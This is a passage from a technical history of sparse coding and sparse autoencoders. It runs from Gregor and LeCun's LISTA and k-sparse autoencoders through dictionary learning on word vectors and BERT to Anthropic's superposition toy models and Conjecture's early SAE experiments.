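z = ReLU(ηDᵀx − ηλ)

This is an SAE encoder whose weights, W_enc = ηDᵀ, are tied to the dictionary. The penalty on activity becomes a bias of −ηλ on every entry.

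Denil proved this result for η = 1, and *Dictionary learning for fast classification based on soft-thresholding* (2014) repeats the derivation. Denil wanted to explain why Adam Coates and Andrew Ng had classified images so well in 2011 with this simple formula, which they had treated as an alternative to sparse coding.

We can test a single step on the 120-degree dictionary from the first section, again with x = d₁ + d₂. With η = 2/3 and λ = 0.05, the first iteration gives (0.3, 0.3, 0), the second gives (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the third gives about (0.63, 0.63, 0). The iterations converge to (0.9, 0.9, 0). The first step already selects the right elements, but their coefficients are only a third of their final values.

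When two elements are similar, one step can also activate the wrong one. Suppose d₁ and d₂ have an inner product of 0.9 and x = d₁. With η = 0.5 and λ = 0.1, one step gives strengths of 0.45 and 0.40, while the full search ends at 0.9 and 0. Later iterations fix this through "explaining away", in which the term −ηDᵀDz makes active elements suppress others that overlap with them, as in Olshausen and Field's 1996 model. O'Neill and Klindt (2024) proved in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that training a one-pass encoder cannot remove such errors entirely.

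### Learned iterations

Gregor and LeCun (2010), in *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding*, proposed a compromise between one pass and a full search. Their encoder, LISTA (learned iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm), repeats the update

z ← h(Wx + Sz)

a fixed number of times, where h moves every entry towards zero by a threshold and sets it to zero if it would change sign. In the original algorithm, the dictionary determines W, S and the thresholds. Gregor and LeCun instead kept the dictionary fixed and trained all three on pairs of inputs and optimal codes. An encoder trained this way only has to work for inputs like those in its training data, so it can get by with far fewer iterations.

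They measured the squared difference between predicted and optimal codes on 10-by-10-pixel image patches. FISTA, in the last row, is an accelerated version of iterative soft thresholding and requires no training.

| Encoder | Error, 100 elements | Error, 400 elements |
|---|---|---|
| One pass, S-shaped function (tanh) | 8.6 | 10.7 |
| One pass, soft threshold | 3.29 | 4.82 |
| LISTA, 1 iteration | 1.50 | 2.45 |
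| LISTA, 7 iterations | 0.52 | 1.62 |
| FISTA, 1 iteration | 21 | 22 |

FISTA needed 18 iterations to match one iteration of LISTA with a dictionary of 100 elements, and 35 with a dictionary of 400. A trained one-pass encoder with a soft threshold, close to the encoder of a modern SAE, had about twice the error of LISTA with one iteration.

These errors made less difference to classification. Gregor and LeCun also trained encoders based on coordinate descent, which changes one entry of the code at a time, and tested them on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. With codes from overlapping patches, the classifier's error rate was 1.66 per cent with the one-pass encoder and 1.33 per cent with exact codes. They estimated that the exact codes took 37 times as much computing time.

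Denil found that reconstruction accuracy and classification accuracy were surprisingly uncorrelated. This is a reason for caution when citing work from this period in support of SAEs as an interpretability tool. A classifier can do well on a code that spreads one cause over several similar features, but the same code will mislead a researcher who reads it as a description of what a network represents.

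### Average activity and the k largest entries

*Sparse autoencoder* (Ng, 2011), a set of lecture notes, introduced students to the method. Its sparsity constraint keeps each hidden unit, which corresponds to one entry of the code, inactive for most inputs.

The constraint in this kind of autoencoder usually applied to a unit's average activity over the dataset. If ρ is the target and ρ̂ⱼ the actual average for unit j, with activations between 0 and 1, the penalty is

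Σⱼ [ρ log(ρ/ρ̂ⱼ) + (1 − ρ) log((1 − ρ)/(1 − ρ̂ⱼ))]

Bunescu uses a target of 0.05 in lecture slides on the method. The penalty is zero for a unit with an average activation of 0.05, 0.09 for one with an average of 0.2, and 0.49 for one with an average of 0.5. Unlike the L1 penalty, it also rises as the average falls below the target, which discourages units from becoming completely inactive.

Makhzani and Frey (2013), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, objected that a low average activation does not guarantee a sparse code for each input. For example, all the units could be active on the same 5 per cent of inputs. Their autoencoder computes z = Wᵀx + b, keeps the k largest entries and sets the others to zero. Like K-SVD, this limits the number of active elements directly and so avoids shrinkage. OpenAI researchers later used the rule for an SAE trained on GPT-4, in *Scaling and evaluating sparse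 autoencoders* (2024).

Makhzani and Frey also worked out when one pass selects the right elements. If x is an exact sum of k elements with positive strengths between z_min and z_max, and the dictionary has coherence μ, the condition is

kμ ≤ z_min/(2z_max)

In the proof, an active element's inner product is at least z_min − kμz_max after overlap with other active elements, while an inactive element's is at most kμz_max. With μ = 0.1, the condition allows five active elements of equal strength, about as many as the guarantee for a full search allows. If the weakest is half as strong as the strongest, the condition allows only two. A one-pass encoder is therefore most likely to miss weak features that occur alongside strong ones.

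When k was small, some units were selected early in training and kept being selected, while the others received no gradient and stayed "dead". Makhzani and Frey dealt with this by starting at k = 100 and lowering it to 15 over the first half of training. Dead features became a problem again when researchers trained SAEs on language models.

### Features for classifiers and the end of pretraining

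All these systems were built to learn features for other tasks, mainly classification. In his notes, Ng complains that researchers in vision, audio and text had spent years designing features by hand, and he presents the sparse autoencoder as a way to learn them from unlabelled data. Others learned dictionaries of short sound snippets to classify audio.

Makhzani and Frey trained a linear classifier on the codes from a k-sparse autoencoder with 1,000 hidden units and k = 25. It misclassified 1.35 per cent of MNIST digits, compared with 7.20 per cent for the same kind of classifier trained on raw pixels. The best result used three times as many active units at test time as in training, so the sparsest code was not the most useful for classification.

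Researchers also used learned features to initialise deeper networks, a practice called unsupervised pretraining. They trained an autoencoder without labels, copied its encoder weights into the first layer of a classifier, and then trained the whole classifier on labelled examples. Ranzato and colleagues used this method to reduce a large network's error on MNIST from 0.70 to 0.60 per cent, a difference of ten digits in a test set of 10,000. The gain was much larger on NORB, which has 24,300 labelled training photographs of toys. Makhzani and Frey reduced the error there from 12.7 per cent without pretraining to 7.4 per cent with two k-sparse layers.

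Pretraining helped because deep networks were hard to train from random weights and labelled data were scarce. Both problems became less severe. In 2011, Xavier Glorot, Antoine Bordes and Yoshua Bengio showed that deep networks with ReLU units could reach their best performance without pretraining if they had enough labelled data. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained AlexNet on 1.2 million labelled photographs using graphics processors. They skipped unsupervised pretraining to keep the experiments simple, although they expected it to help. A version of AlexNet won that year's ImageNet competition with an error of 15.3 per cent, against 26.2 per cent for the runner-up.

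A supervised network of this kind learns its own features while it learns to classify, so vision researchers had much less reason to train a sparse autoencoder first. Pretraining without labels later returned in language models, which learn by predicting the next token, but this did not require sparse codes. By the time language models became worth explaining, most machine-learning researchers no longer regularly used sparse autoencoders, which matters when assessing what safety groups added.

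### What was available by 2014

Nearly every component of the first SAEs for language models had been published by 2014. Researchers had overcomplete dictionaries with one-pass encoders, soft thresholds and linear decoders. They could make each code sparse with an L1 penalty or by keeping only its k largest entries, and they had a remedy for dead units. Lee and colleagues had also put Matlab code for their algorithms online.

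In 2012, Quoc Le, Ng and colleagues trained a nine-layer sparse autoencoder with a billion connections on 10 million images, using 1,000 machines for three days. One of its units responded to faces, although the images had no labels.

But the data in this work were images and sounds, or codes from an earlier stage of the same feature-learning system. Makhzani and Frey came close to the later use when they trained a second autoencoder on the codes of a first one. They did this to initialise a deeper classifier, not to explain the first autoencoder.

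Other researchers were already trying to explain trained networks. Barez and colleagues describe how Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus visualised the filters of AlexNet in 2014 and found edges in the early layers and more complex patterns in the deeper ones. None of the sparse-coding work described here learned a dictionary from a trained network's activations to find out what the network represented. Doing so would have required no new mathematics, but the sparse-coding researchers had built their encoders for a different purpose.

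## Academics apply dictionary learning to neural representations, 2012 to 2023

Word vectors were the first learned representations that researchers decomposed with dictionary learning. From 2012, a small group of computational linguists broke these vectors down into sparse sums of meanings, and from 2020 a few researchers did the same with transformer activations. Computer vision researchers developed related methods for image classifiers, mostly without reference to the work on language.

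### Word vectors as sums of meanings

A word vector is a list of numbers, often 300 of them, that represents a word by the contexts in which it occurs. "Coffee" and "tea" have similar vectors because they appear in similar sentences. Two programs, word2vec (2013) and GloVe (2014), could learn such vectors with little computation, and language researchers soon used them as the input to most of their systems. The individual numbers rarely mean anything. If we sort the vocabulary by the seventeenth number, the words at the top usually have no common theme.

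Brian Murphy, Partha Talukdar and Tom Mitchell had already worked on this problem in 2012, with a method called non-negative sparse embedding. They started from counts of which words occur together in a large collection of web pages and minimised

Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − Dzᵢ‖² + λ‖zᵢ‖₁, with zᵢ ≥ 0

where xᵢ describes word i. This is the usual L1 loss with a ban on negative entries. Murphy and his co-authors argued that negative entries are implausible as a model of human concepts, because people describe a thing by the properties it has and not by the endless list of those it lacks.

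They used a word intrusion test to find out whether the dimensions meant anything. The researcher takes the words with the highest values on one dimension, adds a word with a low value, and asks people to pick the odd one out. The intruder is easy to spot if the dimension has a clear theme. People found it much more often with the sparse dimensions than with those from a standard matrix factorisation.

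That study used word counts and involved no neural network. In 2015, Manaal Faruqui and colleagues applied sparse coding to pre-trained word vectors, including those from word2vec and GloVe. They turned 300-dimensional vectors into codes with 3,000 entries, about nine-tenths of which were zero. Annotators found the intruder in 57 per cent of cases with the original vectors and in 71 per cent with the sparse codes. The sparse codes also did better on average in standard tasks such as classifying the sentiment of a sentence.

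Sanjeev Arora and colleagues asked a more theoretical question in a 2016 preprint, which a journal published in 2018. A word such as "tie" has several meanings but only one vector, and they wanted to know what that vector contains. They chose pairs of unrelated words, replaced every occurrence of either word in the training text with a single made-up word, and learned the vectors again. The vector of the made-up word was close to a weighted sum of the two original vectors:

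v ≈ αv₁ + βv₂

The rarer word's weight fell only logarithmically with the frequency ratio, so a fairly rare meaning can still be detected.

We can't recover the meanings of "tie" from its vector alone, because any vector can be written as a sum of other vectors in endlessly many ways. Arora and colleagues therefore decomposed the whole vocabulary at once with K-SVD, the algorithm from 2006. They learned about 2,000 directions for 300-dimensional vectors and allowed each word at most five of them. A direction used for "tie" therefore also has to help describe other words, such as "trousers" and "blouse". For "tie", the method found separate directions for clothing, sports results, cables and music. On a test with 200 ambiguous words, it identified the correct meanings about as well as non-native English speakers.

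Arora and colleagues wrote that the senses of a word "reside in linear superposition" within its vector. Templeton and colleagues, who published SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, trace the modern notion of superposition to this work and to Gabriel Goh's 2016 essay *Decoding the Thought Vector*. Goh applied sparse coding to the internal codes of trained networks, including one that generated faces. Some of the directions he found corresponded to recognisable attributes, and adding or removing them changed the picture accordingly. He was using dictionary learning to try to explain a neural network's internals seven years before safety groups published their main SAE papers. Goh later joined OpenAI and worked with Chris Olah on the 2020 articles about circuits in vision models.

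The word-vector researchers also reached the sparse autoencoder. SPINE, which Anant Subramanian and colleagues presented in 2018, is a one-layer autoencoder that expands vectors with 300 dimensions into codes with 1,000 entries between 0 and 1. It limits the average activity of each unit across the vocabulary, as in Ng's lecture notes. A unit could meet a target of 0.15 by taking that value for every word, so Subramanian and colleagues added a second penalty,

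Σⱼ zⱼ(1 − zⱼ)

which is zero for entries of 0 or 1 and largest at 0.5. A unit that always takes the value 0.15 pays about 0.13 per word, while a unit that takes the value 1 for 15 per cent of the words and 0 for the rest pays nothing.

In their intrusion test, people found the odd word in 68 per cent of cases with SPINE codes learned from GloVe, compared with 23 per cent for the original GloVe vectors. For word2vec the figures were 75 and 26 per cent. The method of Faruqui and colleagues scored 28 per cent on GloVe and 42 per cent on word2vec in the same test, far below the 71 per cent that Faruqui's own annotators had reached. Scores evidently depend a lot on the choice of dimensions, intruders and annotators, so they are useful for comparing methods within a study but not across studies. Later attempts to score SAE features have the same weakness.

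In 2019, Abhishek Panigrahi and colleagues at Microsoft Research published Word2Sense, which gives each word a sparse, non-negative vector whose dimensions stand for fine-grained senses. It relies on a topic model (a statistical model of which words occur together) and doesn't decompose the vectors of a neural network. The same year, Juexiao Zhang, Yubei Chen, Brian Cheung and Bruno Olshausen applied dictionary learning to existing word vectors and presented it as a visualisation tool. Many of the directions they found had a clear grammatical or semantic meaning. Olshausen, one of the two inventors of learned sparse coding, had previously studied the visual cortex.

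### From words to words in context

A conventional word vector for "left" is the same in "she left" and "her left hand". Transformers compute a new vector for each occurrence of a word at every layer, taking the surrounding words into account. Most academics studied BERT, which Google released in 2018. The smaller of its two standard versions has an input layer and twelve further layers, each with 768 dimensions.

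By then, interest in taking word vectors apart was fading, and Saphra and Wiegreffe describe the enthusiasm for such analysis as transient. Critics had shown that many interesting properties of word vectors did not affect how well a system performed, and that the vectors' geometry reflected word frequency more than meaning. Interpretability as a whole was growing in computational linguistics, which held its first workshop dedicated to the subject in 2018 and added a track for it at its main conference in 2020. But most interpretability researchers there studied linear probes, attention patterns and single neurons.

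In 2020 Gábor Berend of the University of Szeged learned an overcomplete dictionary for the contextual vectors of BERT, a transformer, and used the sparse codes to identify which sense a word has in a sentence. He recorded how often each sense occurred with each non-zero entry of the code, and used these statistics to classify new sentences. The method reached an F-score of 78.8 across five standard test sets, ahead of more complex systems built for the task. Berend used the codes mainly to improve a classifier, as image researchers had done a decade earlier, and did not set out to catalogue what BERT represents.

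### One dictionary for all the layers of BERT

Zeyu Yun, Yubei Chen, Olshausen and Yann LeCun did set out to do that in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (2021). They worked at Berkeley, New York University and Facebook's research laboratory. LeCun's group had trained encoders to predict sparse codes between 2006 and 2010. The 2021 paper was academic work by the definition in the first section, because the four researchers came to the problem through neuroscience and machine learning and gave scientific curiosity about transformers as their reason for studying it.

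Yun and colleagues turned to dictionary learning because they were dissatisfied with probes. Most probing tasks, such as identifying parts of speech, are too easy to reveal what a transformer is capable of. A probe can also only confirm structure that the researcher already expects, and it gives little indication of where in the network the model learned that structure. Work on word vectors suggested that dictionary learning would produce readable results. In Yun and colleagues' example, the vector for "apple" contains directions for desserts, organisms, fruit and mobile technology, with a larger weight on technology (0.22) than on fruit (0.16). They expected the vectors inside a transformer to break down the same way, into features they called transformer factors.

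The design is unusual in using a single dictionary for all the layers. Each block of a transformer adds its output to the state it receives, through a skip connection, so a direction that an early layer adds should still be present in later layers. A shared dictionary lets researchers follow the same feature from layer to layer. If they train a separate dictionary for each layer, they have to work out afterwards which features correspond.

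Training alternated between two steps, as in 1996:

1. For a batch of 200 vectors, find non-negative codes that minimise ½‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁. Yun and colleagues ran 1,000 iterations of FISTA, the accelerated search method from the previous section, although about 300 would usually have been enough.
2. Take one step that improves the dictionary for these codes, with no column longer than one.

In the second step they weighted each token by the inverse square root of its frequency, to keep common words such as "the" and "a" from dominating the dictionary. A word 100 times as frequent as another gets a tenth of the weight. They tried values of λ between 0.03 and 3 and settled on 0.27.

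The run took 200,000 steps, computed 40 million codes, and lasted about two days on a single Nvidia 1080 Ti, a graphics card for computer games that was already four years old at the time. Yun and colleagues had no trained encoder and solved a full optimisation problem for every vector. Any university group could afford the hardware to do this for a model of BERT's size.

### What the BERT features responded to

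To interpret a feature, Yun and colleagues looked at the 1,000 word occurrences with the highest activation in a given layer. They had first tried the same with BERT's individual dimensions and found no meaning in them. They also averaged these 1,000 activations to get an importance score for the feature in each layer. For some features the score peaks early and then slowly declines, while for others it rises towards the later layers.

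Features of the first kind mostly stood for one meaning of a word. Feature 30 became the paper's main example. In the input layer, its top examples contain the word "left" in all its senses, including left hands and left-wing parties. By layer 2, most of them use "left" as the past tense of "leave", and by layer 4, all of them do. Yun and colleagues then collected sentences with "left" from the Brown corpus, in which linguists have marked the part of speech of every word, and tried to identify the verb from the activation of feature 30 alone:

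| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard part-of-speech tagger | 92.7 | 95.5 | 94.1 |
| BERT fine-tuned for tagging | 97.5 | 95.2 | 96.3 |
| Feature 30 in layer 4 | 97.2 | 95.8 | 96.5 |

Precision is the share of occurrences labelled as verbs that really are verbs, recall is the share of all verbs that the method labels as verbs, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

Remarkably, one number does as well as a fine-tuned network. But the comparison favours the feature, because Yun and colleagues picked it for seeming to respond to this word, while the two taggers have to handle every word in the language. They also used labelled examples to fit the logistic regression that turns the feature's activation into a decision. The comparison does not include a linear probe on all 768 dimensions of layer 4, which would have been a closer rival. The result therefore shows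 that dictionary learning can isolate a distinction that BERT makes, but not that it does so better than a probe.

Features that build up later often corresponded to patterns across several words. For each of these, Yun and colleagues checked what share of the top 200 examples in a layer fitted their description of the pattern. Some of their results, in per cent, are:

| Pattern | Layer 4 | Layer 6 | Layer 8 | Layer 10 |
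|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something unfortunate happened | 94 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| A list of nouns | 8 | 98.5 | 100 | 100 |
| A measurement with its conversion in brackets | 0 | 0 | 64.5 | 95.5 |
| An institution followed by its abbreviation | 0 | 15.5 | 39 | 63 |

The feature for converted measurements is a good example of what an unsupervised method can add, because few linguists would have thought to build a probe for such measurements. In layers 4 and 6, the same feature responds to parts of the pattern, such as brackets and numbers.

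These percentages cover only the strongest activations, and the researchers wrote the descriptions themselves. Some labels fit loosely. The top examples for a feature labelled "male name" include a mushroom species and a dinosaur species. To counter the suspicion that they had picked the best cases, Yun and colleagues released their code and built a website where anyone can look up features.

Yun and colleagues also tested their description of feature 35, which was supposed to detect consecutive adjectives, by changing the text. One of its top examples was a review that calls an album "full of exhilarating, ecstatic, thrilling, fun and sometimes downright silly songs". The activation was 9.5 for the original, 9.2 with different positive adjectives, 8.2 with negative adjectives, and 6.2 with neutral ones such as "natural" and "electronic". It was 7.8 with the first three adjectives removed,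 and 0 for an unrelated sentence. They took this as confirmation of their description. However, the feature responded more strongly to the shortened list of emotional adjectives than to the full list of neutral ones, so "a reviewer's emotional praise or criticism" might be a better description than "consecutive adjectives".

The most abstract features depended on long stretches of text. Yun and colleagues identified which words mattered using an existing method called LIME, which masks random words, records how the activation changes, and fits a linear model that assigns each word a weight. One feature responded to text that repeats itself, whatever the repeated words were. Another responded to the opening of a biography, with a birth date, a full name, family relations and a career. The researchers had no automatic way to tell these features from the sentence-level ones, so they sorted them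 by hand.

All these tests concern the text that activates a feature. Yun and colleagues did not change a feature's activation inside BERT to see whether the model's predictions changed, so they did not establish that BERT uses these directions. Goh had made such changes to his face model in 2016, and they later became standard in work on SAEs.

### The size of the dictionary

Templeton and colleagues write that Yun and colleagues applied "non-overcomplete" dictionary learning to transformers. If that is right, the 2021 dictionary had no more directions than BERT has dimensions, so it could not have provided evidence of superposition in BERT.

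Yun and colleagues write that the number of directions m is typically larger than the dimension d, "so that the representation is overcomplete", but they don't give the m they used. Their website has 532 features, numbered 0 to 531, and the features discussed in the main text of the paper all fall within this range. A dictionary of 532 directions for 768 dimensions would be undercomplete by almost a third, and it would have to serve every layer at once. The website may leave out features that were inactive or hard to read, so the full dictionary could have had more than 768 directions. The number on the website therefore supports Templeton and colleagues' description but doesn't confirm it.

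The answer has little effect on who used overcomplete dictionaries first. Faruqui and colleagues had ten times as many directions as dimensions in 2015, Arora and colleagues had almost seven times as many in 2016, and Berend described his 2020 dictionary for BERT as overcomplete. The algorithm that Yun and colleagues used also works for any dictionary size m, so training a larger dictionary would have taken more computing time but no new method.

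### What followed before September 2023

The 2021 paper drew attention even though it appeared at a workshop, a less prominent venue than a main conference. The technology site Synced covered it within weeks under the headline *Yann LeCun Team Uses Dictionary Learning To Peek Into Transformers' Black Boxes*. A Packt textbook for practitioners has a section on the method, *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*.

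Its present number of citations says little about its early influence, because papers on SAEs have cited it regularly since 2023. A better measure is how many academics decomposed the activations of transformers without labels between June 2021 and September 2023, when the first full papers on SAEs for language models came out. There were at least four such studies:

- Fahim Dalvi and colleagues (2022) grouped BERT's contextual vectors into clusters and had people label them, which produced a dataset with 174 types of concept and a million annotated examples.
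- Berend (2022) used sparse codes to carry word-sense disambiguation from English to 17 other languages. Together with a new way of aligning the languages, this raised the average F-score from 62.0 to 68.5.
- Berend (2023) trained a language model to predict the sparse code of a hidden word instead of the word itself, as a cheaper form of pretraining.
- Hiroaki Yamagiwa and colleagues (2023) applied independent component analysis to vectors from several languages and models, including BERT, and found that many of the components matched across them.

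Only Berend used dictionary learning, and he used it to improve performance on language tasks. Dalvi and Yamagiwa wanted to understand the representations, but their methods cannot describe superposition. Clustering assigns each vector to one group, which amounts to a code with a single active element. Independent component analysis, in its usual form, finds at most as many components as there are dimensions. None of the four scaled up the 2021 experiment or repeated it on a generative model such as GPT-2.

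A blogger outside academia who writes as credwood adapted the published code to GPT-type models in *Sparse Dictionary Learning and Transformer Interpretability*, apparently in 2023. The blogger called the BERT study the most promising work so far in mechanistic interpretability but did not train a dictionary, explaining that two days on a 1080 Ti was more computing time than a private individual had. In the original work, credwood also noticed that the code used only every other layer of BERT, and that the "sentences" in the training data were fragments cut to a certain length, which often began or ended in the middle of a thought.

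Safety researchers who looked for earlier work also concluded that there was little. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Directions in Language Models*, trained SAEs on small language models. In the online discussion of the paper, a reader pointed out that most citations in its introduction were to other safety teams, and listed academic papers on sparsity that it had missed. One author replied that a search for decompositions of activations had turned up "not a huge amount beyond Yun et al's work". The papers on the reader's list mostly took a different approach, training networks to be sparse from the start. But the same author conceded that the list revealed a large gap in their knowledge, so the search is only moderate evidence that little earlier work existed. Nobody in the exchange mentioned Berend's papers, for example.

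Yun and colleagues closed their paper by suggesting that others could use dictionary learning on image models with skip connections, and they named the way attention builds up features as a subject for future research. In 2022, the same four people and Yi Ma published a different kind of study, using sparse coding to learn image representations with a very simple model instead of explaining a complex one. They gave no reason for the change in either paper. Cost can hardly have been the obstacle for a team that included Facebook's chief AI scientist. A lack of interest or of reward for such work seems more likely, but this is a guess because they have not discussed their motives in print.

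### Concepts in image classifiers

Vision researchers regularly factorised the activations of neural networks during these years. They started from a method that Been Kim and colleagues at Google published in 2018. The user collects pictures of a concept, such as stripes, and trains a linear probe to separate their activations from those of random pictures. The probe gives a direction for "stripes", and the user can measure how much a small step in that direction raises the network's score for "zebra". The method can only test concepts that the user thinks of in advance.

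Amirata Ghorbani and colleagues (2019) automated this step with ACE (automatic concept-based explanations), which works on one class of images at a time:

1. Cut each picture of the class into segments at three levels of detail.
2. Pass every segment through the network and record the activations in one layer.
3. Sort the activations into clusters with k-means and discard the segments that fit badly.
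4. Measure the importance of each cluster for the class with Kim's method.

Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, with 25 clusters per class before filtering. For police vans, the word "police" on the side of the vehicle was among the most important concepts.

A k-means cluster is a crude description of a segment that shows both fur and grass. Ruihan Zhang and colleagues at the University of Melbourne replaced the clusters with non-negative matrix factorisation in their invertible concept-based explanations, which they published in 2021. They arranged the activations in a matrix A, with a row for each position in each picture and a column for each channel of the layer, and looked for

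A ≈ UV, with U ≥ 0 and V ≥ 0

The rows of V are the concepts, and each row of U gives each concept's strength at one position. Olah and colleagues at Google had used the same factorisation in 2018 to condense the activations for a picture into a few groups. "Invertible" means that one can replace A with UV in the network and see how much the predictions change, which measures how much the concepts leave out. SAE researchers later adopted the same check for language models.

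Thomas Fel and colleagues released CRAFT as a preprint in 2022 and presented it in 2023. It added a way to split concepts that are too broad. If a concept seems to mix several things, CRAFT collects the image crops that activate it most and factorises their activations in an earlier layer. CRAFT estimates the importance of a concept by varying the strengths of all the concepts at random and calculating what share of the variation in the output is due to each one. Fel and colleagues also tested whether the explanations helped people predict what a classifier would do, and found a significant improvement in two of three scenarios.

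The dictionaries in these studies were much smaller than those of later SAEs. They typically had a few dozen concepts at most, for layers with up to about 2,000 channels, because they were meant to explain a single class to a person, who can't take in thousands of concepts. With so few concepts, they also didn't need an explicit sparsity penalty. The researchers wanted to detect when a classifier relied on the wrong cues, such as the background of a picture, and to justify its decisions to users. A complete inventory of what the network represents would not have helped much more with either task.

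In June 2023, Fel and another group of co-authors connected these methods mathematically by treating concept extraction as dictionary learning. Each method minimises ‖A − UV‖² under different constraints. K-means allows only one active concept per row of U, principal component analysis requires the concepts to be orthogonal, and non-negative factorisation rules out negative entries. This work did not draw on the safety groups' SAEs for language models, whose first full papers came out three months later.

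## Safety-motivated groups turn to dictionary learning, 2020 to 2023

Yun, Chen, Olshausen and LeCun took up dictionary learning in 2021 because linear probes could only confirm what a researcher already expected to find. Safety-motivated groups took it up a year later because they had been trying to explain networks neuron by neuron, and too many of the neurons turned out to be polysemantic.

### Neurons with several meanings

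In 2020, Chris Olah and his colleagues at OpenAI began the Circuits articles, in which they tried to reverse-engineer image classifiers. They looked for neurons in the network InceptionV1 that detect something recognisable, such as a curve or a dog's head, and then read the weights between them as steps in a computation. A weight can be read this way only if the neurons at both ends have a clear meaning. But one neuron in InceptionV1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and such polysemantic neurons become more common in the later layers. The Circuits researchers already suspected that superposition was the cause.

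The problem got worse when several of them moved to Anthropic and turned to language models. In 2021 they could explain small transformers built only from attention layers, which move information between tokens. Ordinary transformers also have multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which contain the neurons. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) call a transformer with a single MLP layer the simplest language model they "profoundly don't understand".

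In 2022 Anthropic tried to make neurons easier to interpret by changing the activation function in the MLP layers. Many neurons seemed to have one meaning when strongly active, but they also responded weakly to other things.

### A network small enough to understand

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, set out to show that a trained network can store more features than it has dimensions, and to find out when it does. They published the work in September 2022. In their experiments a "feature" is one entry of an artificial input x, so the researchers know all the features in advance. Each of the n entries is zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network squeezes x into m dimensions and tries to restore it:

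h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column wᵢ of W is the direction that represents feature i. Training minimises the average of Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

Without the ReLU, the network represents the m most important features at right angles to each other and ignores the rest, much like principal component analysis (PCA). Elhage and colleagues explain this with an approximate formula for the loss of the linear network:

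Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ)²

The left-hand sum falls when the network represents another feature, and the right-hand sum rises when features overlap. In a linear network, the overlap always raises the right-hand sum by at least as much as the extra feature lowers the left-hand one. A ReLU prevents some of the overlap from causing error. If only feature i is active, at strength 1, the false signal for feature j is ReLU(wᵢ·wⱼ + bⱼ). This is zero when the two directions point away from each other, and a negative bias also removes the false signal from small positive overlaps.

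We can check this with one dimension and two equally important features, each active with probability p = 1 − S. If the network gives the dimension to one feature, with W = (1, 0), and always outputs the average for the other, the expected loss is p/3 − p²/4. If it represents the features in opposite directions, with W = (1, −1) and no bias, it makes errors only when both are active, and the expected loss is p²/3. Sharing the dimension is better whenever p is below 4/7. At p = 0.1, the loss is 0.0033 with sharing and 0.031 without.

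Elhage and colleagues found the same pattern in trained networks, with sharp transitions between the solutions. A network with two dimensions and five features of unequal importance represented only the two most important features when the inputs were dense. At 80 per cent sparsity it represented four features as two opposite pairs, and at 90 per cent it represented all five in a pentagon. Features can also form triangles, as in the 120-degree dictionary in the first section. Networks with 80 features and 20 dimensions behaved similarly.

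There is a limit to how much fits. Using a bound from compressed sensing, Elhage and colleagues showed that m dimensions can hold a number of features on the order of

m/(p·log(1/p))

With natural logarithms this is about 22 features per dimension at p = 0.01 and about 145 at p = 0.001, times an unknown constant.

Another experiment tested whether a network can also compute with features in superposition. The network had to output the absolute values of 100 features using 40 neurons. Computing each absolute value separately takes two neurons, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). When the features were dense, each neuron served a single feature. When each feature was active only once in a thousand inputs, all the neurons were highly polysemantic.

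Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI repeated some of the experiments with their own code before publication, so the results are unlikely to come from a programming error. It is less certain how far they apply to real networks, because Elhage and colleagues built the conditions for superposition into the data by using sparse features of unequal importance that outnumber the dimensions. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) extends the experiment to 10,240 features, also with artificial data. It distinguishes strong superposition, in which the network represents every feature, from weak superposition, in which the fraction represented is close to the ratio of dimensions to features, about what the network could represent without overlap.

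### Three remedies and the literature behind them

Anthropic's interest in superposition was partly practical. With a complete list of a model's features, researchers might be able to show that no circuit for deliberate deception exists, an idea that Elhage and colleagues call enumerative safety. Superposition stands in the way because the features no longer correspond to neurons that one can go through one by one. They listed three possible remedies:

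- Train models that have no superposition. An L1 penalty on the hidden activations achieves this in the toy networks, at the price of a higher loss.
- Take an ordinary model and find an overcomplete dictionary for its activations afterwards.
- Change the model just enough to make such a dictionary easier to find.

*Toy Models of Superposition* called dictionary learning on an ordinary model a "relatively standard" sparse coding problem, but predicted that it would be a major engineering challenge. For a large model, the data would be a matrix of millions of neurons by billions of tokens, and the dictionary might have to be a thousand or more times larger than the layer. Nobody would know in advance how many features to look for.

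"Toy Models of Superposition" cites much of the older theory. It takes the case for sparse features from Olshausen and Field's 1997 paper, and it cites David Donoho and Emmanuel Candès on compressed sensing and Simon Thorpe on distributed codes in neuroscience. Elhage and colleagues also asked Alex Dimakis and Piotr Indyk, who work on compressed sensing, for advice. The 57 references include a 2019 paper by Olshausen, Yubei Chen and others on superimposing several whole networks, but not the 2021 dictionary for BERT, which Olshausen and Chen also worked on, or Arora's work on word senses. Anthropic's researchers evidently knew the mathematics but may not have known its closest applications.

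### A test with known answers

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, who worked at the AI safety company Conjecture, took up the dictionary-learning remedy within three months. In December 2022 they posted an interim research report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They wanted to know whether a plain SAE with an L1 penalty finds the right directions or only directions that give a low loss.

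For this they needed data with known answers. They drew random directions, twice as many as there were dimensions, and added up a few of them at a time to make artificial activations. To make the data more realistic, some features were more frequent than others and some tended to occur together. They measured success with the mean max cosine similarity. For true directions g₁ to gₙ and learned directions dⱼ, this is

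(1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(gᵢ, dⱼ)

It equals 1 if the dictionary contains every true direction.

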